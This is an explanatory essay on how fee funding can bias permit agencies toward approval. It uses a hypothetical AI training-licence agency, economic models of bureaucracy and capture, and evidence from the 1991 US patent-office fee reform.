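# When a Licensing Agency Earns More by Issuing More Permits: Capture Risk and How to Separate Safety Decisions from Revenue

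## How a permit agency is paid and why that can affect its decisions

A permit agency is a public body that decides who may do something the law otherwise forbids, such as selling a new drug or running a nuclear reactor. Governments fund these agencies with taxes, charges on the firms that need permits, or both. Charging the firms is common, but an agency that depends on money from the firms it regulates may come to favour them. Lietzan (2023), in *User Fee Programs*, a study of fee design across the US government, treats this as the classic concern about fees. The same concern applies to proposals to license the training of large AI systems, where the agency would exist largely to restrain that training.

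Suppose a government sets up an agency to license large AI training runs, the long computations that companies use to produce new models. The agency employs 200 people, costs $40 million a year, and charges $2 million for every licence it grants. It keeps the fees and has no other income, so it must grant twenty licences a year to cover its costs. Its reviewers have spent three months on the twentieth application, and they have doubts. The review costs the same whatever they decide, but the agency earns the fee only if they grant the licence. If they refuse, it will be $2 million short, enough to pay ten employees at $200,000 each. The staff know this, so they have a reason to approve the application even if nobody lobbies, threatens or bribes them.

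The marginal revenue of approval is the extra money an agency receives if it approves a request instead of refusing it. Here it is $2 million. If the agency charged the same $2 million when a company filed its request, the marginal revenue of approval would be zero, although the industry would still pay the agency's whole budget. The agency would still have some incentive to approve, because companies that expect a refusal may stop filing or train their models in another country, which would reduce the agency's income the next year. But that incentive acts more slowly and is probably weaker. The total an agency collects from an industry is therefore separate from the amount that depends on any one decision.

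### Capture, and the route that runs through the budget

Regulatory capture means that a regulator has come to serve the firms it regulates at the public's expense, however that happens. Some scholars define it more narrowly. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts in early 2024. They count an outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. By that definition, the imaginary licensing agency may not be captured, since no company has tried to influence it. Their list of routes to capture includes lobbying, gifts and donations, the revolving door (officials moving to jobs in the industry, or the reverse), control over the information that officials see, and the influence of shared background and status. The list does not include an agency's own fee income.

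That omission makes sense in a study of what companies do, but funding works differently from the other routes of influence. Lobbying requires a lobbyist, the revolving door works through individual officials' hopes of a later job, and dependence on industry information arises because a developer usually knows its own system better than an outside reviewer does. Fee income depends on none of these because it acts through the agency's budget. It therefore affects an incorruptible director as much as a pliable one, and rules about gifts or later employment don't address it.

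Fee funding can also push an agency in the opposite direction from classic capture. In the model that Wei and colleagues trace to the economist George Stigler's 1971 work, established firms want strict licensing because it keeps rivals out, so a captured agency issues too few permits. An agency that collects a fee for each licence gains from letting those rivals in. But fees can also make ordinary lobbying more effective, because a company's threat to move its training runs abroad is more persuasive if the agency would lose fees that pay some of its staff.

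### Seven ways to pay a regulator

Payment methods differ in what triggers the payment, who pays, who keeps the money, and who sets the volume (the total number of permits or amount of permitted activity). For an agency that keeps what it collects, under a law with no cap (a legal limit on the total quantity of permits), the answers are roughly as follows.

| Method | What triggers payment | Who pays | Who sets the volume | What a refusal costs the agency |
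|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application fee | Filing a request, whatever the outcome | Every applicant | The agency, one approval at a time | Nothing directly |
| Issuance fee and renewal fees | A grant, then each renewal | Successful applicants | The agency, one approval at a time | The whole fee and all later renewals |
| Hourly charge | Staff time on a firm's case | Applicants and permit holders | The agency, one approval at a time | The hours of later inspection |
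| Levy | The calendar | All regulated firms | The agency, one approval at a time | The newcomer's share, or nothing if the law fixes the total |
| Auction receipts | A winning bid | Winning bidders | Whoever decides how many permits to sell | The bid, unless another qualified bidder takes the permit |
| Royalty | Output or sales under a permit | Permit holders | Permit holders too, through how much they produce | A share of all future output |
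| Appropriation (a sum the legislature grants for a period) | A vote of the legislature | Taxpayers | The agency, one approval at a time | Nothing directly |

Agencies can combine several kinds of fees. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charges about $4 million when a company files a new drug application, by Lietzan's figure for fiscal year 2024, and also collects annual fees from drug makers. The US Patent and Trademark Office, which grants exclusive rights to inventions, charges a fairly low filing fee and then further fees after it has allowed the patent, including fees to keep it in force. The office chose this structure to encourage inventors to apply and let them decide later whether the patent is worth keeping. But most of its money now comes from fees it can collect only if it approves the application, which creates a financial reward for approval even if nobody intended one.

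The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, bills firms by the hour. It sets the rate by dividing the cost of its licensing and inspection work by the staff hours it expects to spend. Longer reviews bring in more money, so any distortion would be towards slow reviews more than favourable ones. Approving a plant does still lead to more billable work, because a licensed plant needs inspections for years.

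Levies differ in whether an agency can raise more money by licensing more firms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank supervisor, charges banks twice a year according to their assets, and the Comptroller decides how much to raise. More banks, or bigger ones, give the office a larger base to charge. Congress gives the NRC much less discretion, requiring it to recover its enacted budget, minus certain exclusions, from the firms it regulates, partly through an annual fee. Under that rule, if the imaginary AI agency had a $40 million bill to split equally among twenty companies, each would pay $2 million. If it licensed a twenty-first, each would pay about $1.9 million, and the agency, still funded entirely by the industry, would receive the same $40 million.

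Only a minority of price and network regulators charge fees tied to a particular decision. The OECD's *Financial resources* reports a 2021 survey of 57 economic regulators in fields such as energy, water and transport. Half were funded by fees alone, 28 percent by the national budget alone, and 22 percent by both. Among those with fee income, only 19 percent charged for a specific activity such as processing a licence application. Most charged periodic fees based on the revenue or activity of firms in the sector. The survey is not direct evidence about safety regulators, and a fee based on an industry's revenue still gives the regulator a stake in the industry's size.

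Auction and royalty revenue depends on the value of the permitted activity, so it can far exceed what it costs to run an agency. Offering more permits at auction does not always raise more money, since each extra permit may lower the price of the rest. Royalties continue for as long as the permit holder produces.

### Who keeps the money

Retained revenue is money the agency may keep and spend. GAO's *Federal User Fees* (2015), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, explains that an agency needs one legal authority to charge a fee and another to use the proceeds. The Miscellaneous Receipts Act requires US agencies to pass what they collect to the treasury unless Congress makes an exception. Lietzan describes two kinds of exception. Congress may direct the money into an account earmarked for a purpose, which the agency may or may not be able to draw on without a further vote. Or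 it may credit the money to the agency's own budget, where it is usually ready to spend. Although the payer sees no difference, where the money goes matters to an official who is wondering how refusing a permit would affect next year's staffing.

Sending permit fees to the treasury removes the agency's direct stake in issuing permits, but not the government's. Of the fee-funded regulators in the OECD survey, 38 percent reported that fee money could be used outside their own budget, usually by the central government. Ministers and legislators who rely on permit income have a reason to want more permits, and they appoint the agency's head, write its statute and approve its funding.

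A case from outside licensing shows that even an industry's opponents can gain a financial stake in its sales. In 1998 the attorneys general of the US states settled their lawsuits against the major tobacco manufacturers for over $250 billion across 25 years. DeMuth and Greve (2016), in *Agency Finance in the Age of Executive Government*, point out that the payments depend on future tobacco sales. States that had sued over the cost of smoking now had an income that shrinks when people smoke less. DeMuth and Greve are critics of agencies that raise their own money, and they call their evidence sketchy, but the terms of the settlement don't depend on their wider argument.

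### Is this one safe, and how many should there be?

A permit agency may face two decisions that look alike from outside. The safety decision is whether an applicant or activity is safe enough to permit. The volume decision is how many permits, or how much permitted activity, to allow in total. Forty AI training runs might each pass the safety decision but together advance the technology faster than the government wants. Many safety regulators never make a volume decision, because they approve whatever meets the standard without limiting the total. An agency created to limit the expansion of AI would have to make one, or someone would have to make it on the agency's behalf.

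Fee revenue can influence both how many licences an agency issues and how it judges safety, and a cap on licences changes which decision is affected. Suppose the law allows fifteen licences a year, the agency keeps a fee for each one it issues, and thirty companies apply. If twenty-five meet the safety standard, refusing a doubtful applicant costs the agency nothing, because another company takes the place and pays the same fee. The safety decision is then protected even though the agency still depends on approval fees. But the agency has a reason to want a higher cap, since a sixteenth licence would bring in another fee. If only ten companies meet the standard, five places are left unfilled and each refusal costs the agency a fee. This is a good reason to treat who sets the number of licences and who judges safety as separate questions, and to ask the first of the treasury as well as the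 agency.

### Why governments charge fees anyway

US federal agencies collected $571.6 billion in user fees of all kinds in fiscal year 2022, more than three times the total twenty years earlier, according to Lietzan. Governments have reasons unrelated to favouring industry for charging these fees.

The oldest argument for funding an agency through fees is that users should bear the cost. GAO's 2008 design guide, *Federal User Fees*, argues that fees spare taxpayers from paying for services that mainly benefit identifiable users, and that they can promote efficiency because people who pay for a service request only as much as they value. The efficiency argument is weaker for permits. As Lietzan observes, a firm that cannot enter the market without approval will probably apply whatever the fee, so the fee does little to limit demand. The public also benefits from a careful drug review, not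 just the applicant. For routine meat inspection, by contrast, Congress has made the United States bear the cost rather than the meat packers.

Fees can also let staffing grow with the workload. If applications double, so does the income from application fees, and the agency doesn't have to persuade a legislature to provide it. GAO gives drug and pesticide review as examples, where fees may add to the annual appropriation and pay for faster decisions. This is a serious advantage for an agency in a field that changes from month to month, because an underfunded regulator can fail in other ways that firms may like as much as leniency.

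Fee funding can also make an agency more independent of yearly politics. Ninety percent of the regulators in the OECD survey had their budgets set annually, and the OECD regards budget-setting as one of the points where undue influence is most likely. It recommends safeguards such as clear criteria and multi-year forecasts, and its work on regulators' independence makes a similar case for multi-year funding. Letting an agency keep its fees gives it more independence than multi-year funding does. In November 2014, opponents of President Obama's changes to immigration policy announced that they would block them through the budget of the agency that processes immigration applications. According to DeMuth and Greve, they had to retract this a few days later because their staff had discovered that the agency ran almost entirely on application fees and did not need their money. People may see this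 as protection from political meddling or as the loss of a democratic check, depending largely on their view of the policy.

The independence is only partial. Fee-funded regulators told the OECD that their main financial threat was trouble in the sector they oversee. A shrinking industry is bad luck for most of them, but it could be a sign of success for an agency whose task is to slow an industry down. If a levy on the industry's revenue funded that agency, its success would cut its own budget.

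The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on how agencies should work, accepts the use of fees. In *User Fees* (2023), it urges Congress and agencies to consider whether any feature of a fee programme might improperly affect decisions or appear to. Appearances matter because people will be less likely to heed an agency's warnings if they believe, even wrongly, that industry controls it.

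### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Showing that fees change an agency's decisions would not by itself show that they cause harm. Lietzan notes that an agency may already be too inclined to refuse, in which case pressure to favour fee payers could correct that bias. The evidence therefore has to address both whether fees change decisions and whether the changed decisions are worse.

Economists can use theory to work out when an agency with a stake in approval would approve too much, but not how far real agencies do so. To measure that, researchers use natural experiments, in which fees or funding changed for some applicants and not others for reasons unrelated to the merits of their cases. Patents and banking provide such experiments, but a bad patent or a weak bank is a different kind of mistake from an unsafe product. Drug approval is closer to the safety decision, and researchers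 can count the approved drugs that later proved harmful. However, fees were introduced together with faster reviews, which may also cause harm, so the two effects are hard to separate.

A randomised trial separates cause from coincidence better than the other kinds of evidence on this question. One exists on how auditors are paid, but auditors are private firms, so applying its results to a public licensing agency needs some justification. Case histories of agencies with a dual mandate (a legal duty both to promote an industry and to regulate its safety) cover the right kind of institution, but revenue, politics, staffing and friendships all influence the same officials, which makes the effect of revenue hard to isolate. Statutes and auction records can show who receives permit money and who decides how many permits to sell, but not whether officials follow the rules when large sums are involved.

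## What economic theory predicts

A single decision shows most simply what a fee does. Suppose a licence would bring the public a benefit worth B, and the licensed activity has a probability p of causing a harm that would cost H. Officials who cared only about the public would approve whenever B was at least as large as the expected harm, pH. Now let the agency keep an issuance fee f, and let λ be the weight officials put on a dollar of agency revenue compared with a dollar of public benefit. They approve when

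B + λf ≥ pH

so the highest risk they will accept is (B + λf)/H.

If a permit has a benefit of $10 million and a possible harm of $1 billion, officials accept risks of up to 1 percent without the fee. With a $2 million fee and a λ of 2.5, λf is $5 million and the limit rises to 1.5 percent.

Raising the limit by half a percentage point matters because the extra licences are the most dangerous ones. Suppose 100 companies apply in a year, with risks spread evenly from zero to 5 percent. An agency that accepts risks up to 1 percent issues 20 licences and should expect 0.1 accidents from them. An agency that accepts risks up to 1.5 percent issues 30 and should expect 0.225 accidents, which is more than twice as many accidents from 50 percent more licences. The ten extra licences bring in $20 million in fees, but their expected harm exceeds their benefit to the public by $25 million.

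The fee changes hardly any decisions if almost every applicant's risk is well under 1 percent or well over 1.5 percent. If the possible harm, H, is $100 billion, the fee raises the limit only from 0.01 percent to 0.015 percent, a difference too small for any reviewer to detect. The fee would then probably affect decisions by biasing the risk estimate, since an official who would never knowingly approve a risk above the limit can still interpret an ambiguous test result in the applicant's favor.

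### What an application fee changes

The agency collects the same application fee whether it approves or refuses a permit, so the fee doesn't affect its decision, and the limit goes back to 1 percent.

An agency paid for each filing still gains when more companies file, and companies will consider their chances of approval before they do. If a licence is worth $10 million to a company, a $2 million filing fee is worth paying only if the company puts its chance of approval at 20 percent or higher. A reputation for refusing would therefore reduce filings, though probably not by much among firms that can't operate without a permit. The agency could also gain by refusing applicants in a way that encourages them to reapply, since it would collect a second fee while appearing strict.

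An application fee also has to cover the cost of the review, or the agency loses money when it refuses a permit. *Does Agency Funding Affect Decisionmaking?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2013) reports that in fiscal year 2011 the US patent office charged a large company $1,090 to examine an application, but an average examination cost about $3,600. Refusing the application left the office roughly $2,500 short, while granting it brought in another $1,510 at once and up to $7,570 in renewal fees over the next eleven and a half years, at almost no further cost.

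### An agency that always wants more money

The approval rule does not specify the value of λ, and economists disagree about it. In *The Peculiar Economics of Bureaucracy*, Niskanen (1968) assumed that the head of a public agency tries to maximize its total budget. He argued that a larger budget brings higher salary, reputation and power, and makes it easier to run the agency and to make changes in the public interest. He therefore thought the assumption would work even for officials who care little about money.

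Niskanen's agency offers the legislature a whole programme for a single budget, which the legislature can only accept or reject. In his worked example, a competitive industry would produce 100 units of the service, and a private monopoly would produce 50, because each extra unit it sells lowers the price of the rest. The agency produces about 167. The last unit costs 158 to produce and is worth 33 to the people who use it. The legislature pays because the early units are worth far more than they cost, and the agency spends that surplus on the later ones. An auditor would find no waste, because the agency produces far too much but does so at the lowest possible cost, which the budget just covers.

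Niskanen wrote about agencies funded by appropriations and left bodies that sell part of their output, such as the Post Office, for later work. DeMuth and Greve observe that scholars have generally continued to assume that regulators try to maximise appropriations, which fits badly when an agency finances itself. A fee-funded agency can increase its income by approving more permits, without having to persuade a legislature.

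Frakes and Wasserman, two law professors, applied the model to patents on that basis. At the extreme, their budget-maximising office would grant every application. But Congress wouldn't believe that every invention deserved a patent, so the office favours approval only as far as it can without detection, and most strongly where a grant earns most. In the notation above, λ is positive every year, even when the agency has plenty of money. Niskanen also expected agencies to spend a significant part of their time promoting demand for what they supply, and an application fee would reward them for doing so.

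Researchers could refute this version by finding an agency that favours lucrative applicants when it is short of money but not when it is well funded. Niskanen himself proposed comparing a public agency's output and costs with those of a private firm doing similar work. He admitted that this test fails when the agency is the only supplier, as a permit agency usually is, and suggested comparing the same agency at different times instead.

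The weakest part of Niskanen's model is its account of what officials want. Frakes and Wasserman review studies that find little sign of officials earning more when their agency's budget grows, and whether they gain prestige or power is mostly untested. They also report that scholars have largely rejected the idea that Congress simply accepts whatever an agency tells it. Miller and Moe note that critics most often attack the assumption of budget maximisation, suggesting for example that officials want slack, meaning money beyond what the work requires. This may not change much for a permit agency, because a renewal fee that costs almost nothing to earn is nearly all slack, so officials who wanted slack would also want to approve permits. DeMuth and Greve say that few scholars now defend the model in its simple form, although most still accept that agencies try to grow and want money, among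 other things.

### An agency that only wants enough

Officials may want money because they believe in the agency's work and can't do it without staff. Frakes and Wasserman call this the benevolent but resource-constrained agency. Its officials would rather ask the legislature for higher fees than let revenue influence a decision, but legislatures often refuse. λ is zero while income covers costs, so officials apply the standard honestly, but it rises when income falls short.

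The imaginary AI licensing agency charges $2 million for each licence it issues and breaks even at twenty. Suppose thirty companies apply. If twenty-two meet the safety standard, the agency has $4 million to spare, and its well-meaning officials refuse the other eight. Officials who wanted to maximise the budget would look for a twenty-third company to license. If only sixteen meet the standard, the agency is $8 million short, and its officials must cut spending or license four companies that don't meet it.

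Frakes and Wasserman list several ways that a patent office can develop such a shortfall. Patent holders may stop renewing, applications may become more complex and take longer to examine, or more applications may come from small applicants, who pay half price. New applications may also grow faster than the stock of old patents whose renewal fees fund examinations. This last problem would affect any regulator that relied on renewal fees in a fast-growing industry.

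For a safety regulator, the most worrying cause of lost fee income is a decline in the quality of applications. When more applications deserve refusal, an agency that judges them honestly issues fewer permits and earns less, so the pressure to approve them grows. An issuance fee that did no harm for years because nearly every applicant passed could start to do harm once companies proposed riskier projects.

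A well-meaning agency would also try to raise the money with as little harm as possible. Frakes and Wasserman illustrate this with a patent office that needs another $6,800. In a field where holders renew 90 percent of patents, one extra grant brings in $6,813 on average. Where they renew 10 percent, it brings in $757, so the office would need nine. The office will therefore relax its standards for one patent in the first field rather than nine in the second. This probably does less harm with patents, but it may not with safety permits if the applicants who pay the most also run the largest and most hazardous projects.

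Both kinds of agency favour applicants who bring in more money, so researchers couldn't use that pattern alone to tell which kind they had found. In the models, the well-meaning agency favours those applicants only when it is short of money, while the budget maximiser always does. Frakes and Wasserman built the models to test this difference on patent records.

Even clear evidence on timing would reveal little about officials' motives. Frakes and Wasserman point out that examiners may approve more in lean years because a shortfall would end their overtime. That is ordinary self-interest, but it would look the same in the data as approving more to raise fee revenue. Renewal fees are also a slow remedy. The first arrives three and a half years after the grant, so officials would have to foresee the shortage and expect it to last. The model also mostly leaves out cost cutting. Frakes and Wasserman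 mention a hiring freeze but set it aside because it would leave the office less able to handle its applications. A safety agency might well make its reviews less thorough rather than openly lower its standard, and either choice would let some unsafe projects through.

### What the industry wants from its regulator

Both models treat applicants as people who pay and wait, whereas Stigler's theory of regulation starts from what firms want. In *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Carrigan and Coglianese set out his argument that industries compete to have the state's power to compel people used in their favour. A subsidy attracts newcomers who take a share of it, so established firms generally prefer rules that keep newcomers out. They tend to get these rules because each firm has a lot at stake, while an ordinary voter has little reason even to learn about them.

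An issuance fee, by contrast, gives an agency a reason to grant more licences. The two theories also differ about who should struggle to get one. If Stigler was right, newcomers should face most of the refusals and delays, and existing firms should get exemptions from new requirements. An agency motivated by revenue would treat newcomers as well as existing firms if both paid the same. Researchers could look for this difference by comparing how agencies treat newcomers and existing firms with similar safety records.

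Stigler's own evidence was weak. He found that US states had licensed larger occupations earlier, but described the results as not robust. Carrigan and Coglianese add that states may have licensed those occupations first because their customers most needed protection. Within a few years of his article, the United States had deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that industries keep the barriers they want. It also adopted new environmental and consumer rules that businesses opposed. Later economists softened the theory. In Sam Peltzman's version, regulators balance the interests of industry and consumers to get the most political support, so no group gets everything it wants.

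Stigler also paid little attention to the difference between legislators, who write the rules, and officials, who apply them. An agency's fee income mostly concerns the officials. But one of his closing remarks bears directly on how to pay a regulator. He thought lecturing the commissioners who oversaw the railways was useless. To get a different commission, he wrote, one would have to change its political support and “reward commissioners on a basis unrelated to their services to the carriers”.

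### When a few firms pay for everything

Stigler's point about large stakes also applies to the agency's own income. If five firms each pay an equal share of a $40 million budget, losing one costs the agency $8 million, a fifth of its income. If 500 firms split the budget equally, losing one costs $80,000.

This can restore an incentive that a good fee design was supposed to remove. Suppose the agency charges annual fees and no issuance fee, and one of its five payers asks to license a new project. If officials see a 10 percent chance that the firm will leave the country after a refusal, refusing lowers the agency's expected income next year by $800,000. With λ still at 2.5, the highest acceptable risk in the first example rises from 1 percent to 1.2 percent, although no fee depends on the decision. A law that fixes the agency's total income would protect the budget, but if the firm left,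 the other four would each pay $10 million instead of $8 million and would complain. Five firms can also agree on a common position far more easily than 500 can.

The mechanism predicts that an agency will grow more lenient towards a firm as the firm's share of the agency's budget rises. If a firm's share grew because a rival closed, and the agency treated the firm no differently afterwards, that would count against the prediction. Comparing large payers with small ones would prove little, because large payers tend to be large firms, which have better lawyers and may have better safety departments.

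A firm's threat to leave is stronger when it has a good alternative. If the firm needs the licence to reach its customers, it depends on the agency at least as much as the agency depends on it, and officials who know this can refuse with less fear. If it can take the same project to another country and still sell to the same customers, supplying a fifth of the agency's budget gives it real leverage.

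### Revenue is easy to count and safety isn't

An agency's staff also decide how to spend their time. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied employees who have several duties, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to stop encouraging curiosity and creative thinking and to drill the basic skills that the tests cover.

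In a simple version of the model, an employee receives a fixed wage plus a rate α for each unit of measured output. The best contract makes the following as large as possible, given how the employee will respond to it:

employer's gain − employee's cost of effort − ½rα²σ²

Here r is the employee's dislike of risk and σ² is the random error in the measurement. The last term is the cost of making pay depend partly on luck. The new element is in the first term, the employer's gain. When all of an employee's tasks draw on the same supply of attention, raising α for the measured task takes attention away from the unmeasured ones, and this gain can fall. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even if the employer has a good measure of output and the employee responds strongly to bonuses.

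Permit agencies have an extreme form of this problem. They can count fee income to the dollar each month, but safety shows up mainly as accidents that don't happen. In the first example, the strict agency expects 0.1 accidents a year and the lenient one expects 0.225. Over a director's five-year term, the strict agency has about a 61 percent chance of having no accidents, and the lenient one has about a 32 percent chance. A legislature that judged directors by accidents would therefore often reward the wrong one, and it would be tempted to judge them by fee income instead.

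Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by removing the rewards for competing tasks. Since nobody can reliably reward an agency for disasters it prevented, the second approach looks more useful here, and it means that the agency's revenue should not depend on its permit decisions. They also conclude that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another, which would put the people who raise revenue in a different office from those who judge safety. They find that an employer should restrict outside activities most when the main work is hard to measure. By that reasoning, a safety regulator has less justification than most organisations for also running a promotional programme.

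If this theory is right, an agency that starts to depend on fees should issue more permits, and issue them faster, while its reviews get worse, without anyone deciding to lower the standard. The theory would be wrong about an agency whose reviews stayed as good after the change. Testing this requires a measure of quality that the agency wasn't using, such as how many approved products later fail.

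The analogy with employees is limited because reviewers don't earn commission on permits, and fees affect them only through budgets, overtime and job security. A fixed wage also works only if people will do a decent job without a bonus, which is plausible for safety staff but remains an assumption. Taxpayer funding solves only part of the problem. A legislature can still measure how long reviews take, and an agency under pressure to be quick may neglect safety even if it collects no fees.

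### An auctioneer can gain from scarcity

Suppose an agency auctions identical one-year permits and the price, in millions of dollars, is P = 100 − Q, where Q is the number of permits sold. Selling a thirty-first permit brings in $69 million from its buyer but lowers the price of the other thirty by $1 million each, so the agency gains only $39 million. After the fiftieth permit, each additional sale reduces total revenue.

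| Permits sold | Price when P = 100 − Q ($m) | Revenue ($m) | Price when P = 200 − Q ($m) | Revenue ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 2,100 | 170 | 5,100 |
| 50 | 50 | 2,500 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 70 | 30 | 2,100 | 130 | 9,100 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 120 | none sold | none | 80 | 9,600 |

A seller who wants revenue will therefore issue too many permits only if the safe cap (the most permits that safety allows) is below the number that brings in the most money. If the safe cap is 30, the seller would gain $400 million by issuing 50. If the safe cap is 70, the seller would still prefer to stop at 50, which is fewer than safety allows. In the second case, the seller is like Niskanen's private monopoly, which produces too little, and not like his public agency, which produces too much.

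That protection can disappear as the industry grows. If demand rises to P = 200 − Q, revenue peaks at 100 permits. A treasury that had no financial reason to go beyond 70 would now gain $900 million by going to 100. At a cap of 30, the gain from one more permit rises from $39 million to $139 million. The seller now gives up far more revenue by keeping the same cap, even though neither its motives nor the safe number of permits has changed.

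With a fixed price per permit, revenue has no such turning point. At $2 million each, every permit adds $2 million until no one else will pay that much, and growing demand increases the number the agency can sell at that price. In this respect, a fixed fee is a worse design than an auction for an agency with a duty to limit the number of permits.

The auction's turning point depends on the agency selling all the permits at once and on the permits expiring. If permits last for decades, an agency that has sold fifty at $50 million each can sell ten more the next year at $40 million each. It collects another $400 million, while the earlier buyers' permits lose value. Buyers who expect this will bid less in the first auction, so even a government that cared only about money might want a law against selling more. The example also assumes that the agency knows the demand curve, but in a new industry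 it can only guess.

In real auctions, theory predicts that a government that wants revenue will press for a higher cap when an extra 1 percent of permits would lower the price by less than 1 percent, and will defend the existing cap when the price would fall by more. If governments loosen caps even when this loses them money, revenue isn't their motive, and lobbying or worry about high prices is the likelier explanation.

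## Natural experiments with patent and bank fees

In theory, an agency that wants to maximise its budget favours lucrative applicants every year, while a well-meaning agency does so only when it is short of money. In 1991, Congress changed how it funded the US patent office, which gave researchers a natural experiment for distinguishing between the two.

### How the patent office came to live on fees

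Before 1991, fees covered roughly half of the patent office's costs, and taxpayers covered most of the rest. The Omnibus Budget Reconciliation Act of 1990 then added a 69 percent surcharge to certain patent fees and made the office almost entirely dependent on fees. The office's annual report for 1991, which Frakes and Wasserman cite, gives a budget of more than $370 million, of which $3 million, less than 1 percent, came from general tax revenue.

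Much of the office's fee income depended on granting patents. According to its reports, the filing, search and examination fees that every applicant pays supplied 31.3 percent of its patent income in 2009 and 28.7 percent in 2010. Issuance and renewal fees, which only successful applicants pay, supplied more than half.

Until 2011 Congress set the main fees itself, and each year it decided how much of the proceeds the office could spend. If the fees came to less than the authorised sum, Congress didn't make up the difference. In fiscal year 2009 the office could spend up to $2.01 billion but collected only $1.874 billion, leaving it $136 million short. When the fees exceeded the authorised sum, Congress usually spent the excess on other parts of government, a practice known as fee diversion.

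### Comparing changes in grant rates

Application quality and patent law both change over time, so a rise or fall in the share of applications the office granted after 1991 would prove little. Frakes and Wasserman therefore used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period.

Suppose the office granted 70 percent of semiconductor applications before a reform and 72 percent afterwards, while its rate for toys and games fell from 65 percent to 60 percent. If the semiconductor rate would also have fallen by 5 points without the reform, then the reform added 7 points to it, even though the observed increase was only 2. The office may always have granted a higher share of semiconductor applications, perhaps because those companies have better lawyers, but a constant gap between the two rates does not affect this estimate.

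Semiconductors and amusement devices are the real extremes in the study, but the percentages here are invented. Before the reform, owners paid the first renewal fee on about 94 percent of semiconductor patents and about 62 percent of amusement device patents. The fee schedule was the same for both, so the office could expect more money from granting a semiconductor patent.

With 37 groups of technologies, Frakes and Wasserman could use the whole range of renewal rates. In simplified form, their main equation is

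G = a + b + β(After × R) + error

G is the grant rate for one technology in one year. The term a stands for everything permanent about that technology, and b for everything that affected all technologies in that year. After is 0 before the reform and 1 afterwards. R is the share of the technology's patents that owners had typically renewed in the years up to 1990, a period chosen because the reform couldn't have influenced those renewals. If β is positive, grant rates rose more, or fell less, in the technologies that earned the office more money.

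They also compared large companies, which paid full fees, with small applicants, including individual inventors, small businesses and non-profit organisations, which paid half. Examiners can see an applicant's size in the file, but they can only guess from past records whether a patent's owner will renew it.

Earlier researchers could calculate grant rates by type of patent only from 2001 onward, ten years too late to study the reform. Frakes and Wasserman used freedom of information requests to obtain records from 1983 to 2010. In an average year, the office received about 259,000 applications and closed about 190,000, either because it granted a patent or because the applicant gave up. The grant rate, the share of closed applications that ended in a patent, averaged 70 percent.

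### What happened after 1991

Grant rates rose by 5.9 percentage points more with each additional ten points in a technology's renewal rate. The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. Frakes and Wasserman also compared the quarter of technologies with the highest renewal rates to the quarter with the lowest, which avoids assuming a linear effect. The gap in grant rates between the two groups widened by 6.8 points.

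The gap between large and small applicants widened by 6.4 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 3 to 10. This is hard to attribute to large companies always filing better applications, since the method removes any advantage they already had. Large companies also renew more of their patents, but the estimate hardly changed when Frakes and Wasserman accounted for that.

A change of this size would matter to the office's finances. At 2011 fees and average renewal rates, the office collects about $5,700 over twelve years from a patent granted to a large company. If the whole 6.4 points consisted of extra grants to large companies, every hundred applications from them would eventually bring in about $37,000 more, an increase of about 7 percent on roughly $509,000. For comparison, the office's shortfall in 2009 was just under 7 percent of its planned budget. Most of the extra money would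 arrive years later, because it comes from renewals.

The estimates measure favouritism between types of applicant, not how many patents the office granted because of its fees. Patents to small applicants also earn money, so the office had some reason to approve those too. If it had relaxed its standard equally for everyone, the difference-in-differences would be zero. The gap could also have widened partly because the office became stricter with small applicants. Frakes and Wasserman infer a wider bias towards approval from this favouritism.

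Congress gave small applicants a discount to encourage them to invent, but the discount makes them less profitable to the office. If the estimates of this favouritism are right, some small applicants paid lower fees but had a worse chance of getting a patent, while their larger competitors found patents easier to obtain.

### The effect of being short of money

To test whether the bias depended on the office's finances, Frakes and Wasserman calculated a yearly score, equal to the revenue from patent issuance and renewal fees divided by the net cost of examining the applications awaiting a decision. A low score means the office had little money relative to its pending work. The score averaged 0.40 over the period and usually stayed within about 0.1 of that.

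They then let the reform's effect vary with the score and, in a separate calculation, with fee diversion. The table gives the results in percentage points, worked out from their coefficients.

| Situation after the reform | Extra change for a technology with a renewal rate ten points higher | Extra change for large applicants over small ones |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 0.3, short of money | 8.3 | 9.7 |
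| Score of 0.4, average | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Score of 0.5, better off | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Years of strong fee diversion, to 2003 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Later years, with weaker diversion | 10.5 | 12.2 |

The first three rows fit the well-meaning agency better than the budget maximiser. An office that always wanted more money should also have favoured lucrative applicants at a score of 0.5, but most of the effect has gone at that score. Frakes and Wasserman found the same pattern when they compared periods of high and low scores using only the years after the reform.

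Their conclusion is reasonable, but the score can't show when a well-meaning agency would start letting its finances influence its decisions. It measures whether the office's finances were improving or worsening. No value marks the point where income covered costs, because the cost side includes every application in the queue, although the office never expected to examine them all in one year. The figures therefore show that the bias weakened as the finances improved, but not that it disappeared whenever the office could cover its costs.

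The last two rows concern whether Congress or the office kept the fees. From 1992 to 1998, Congress let the office spend its ordinary fees but restricted its use of the surcharge. From 1999 to 2003, Congress withheld a fixed sum each year and released some of the previous year's fees. The office could not use about $304 million of the fees it collected in fiscal year 2002. From 2004, Congress generally let the office spend up to its expected income, and the bias was then much larger.

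### Why the two results pull against each other

The bias toward profitable applicants was smallest in the years when Congress diverted the most fees from the patent office. If a shortage of money caused the bias, diverting fees should have made it worse.

The approval rule from the theory helps explain this. The financial incentive to approve is λf, where λ is the weight officials put on money and f is the fee they gain from approving. A shortage raises λ. Diversion may also raise λ, but it reduces how much of f the office can spend. If an extra grant adds nothing to next year's budget, officials have no financial reason to make it, however short of money they are. The smaller bias in the diversion years suggests that the reduction in spendable fees outweighed any rise in λ.

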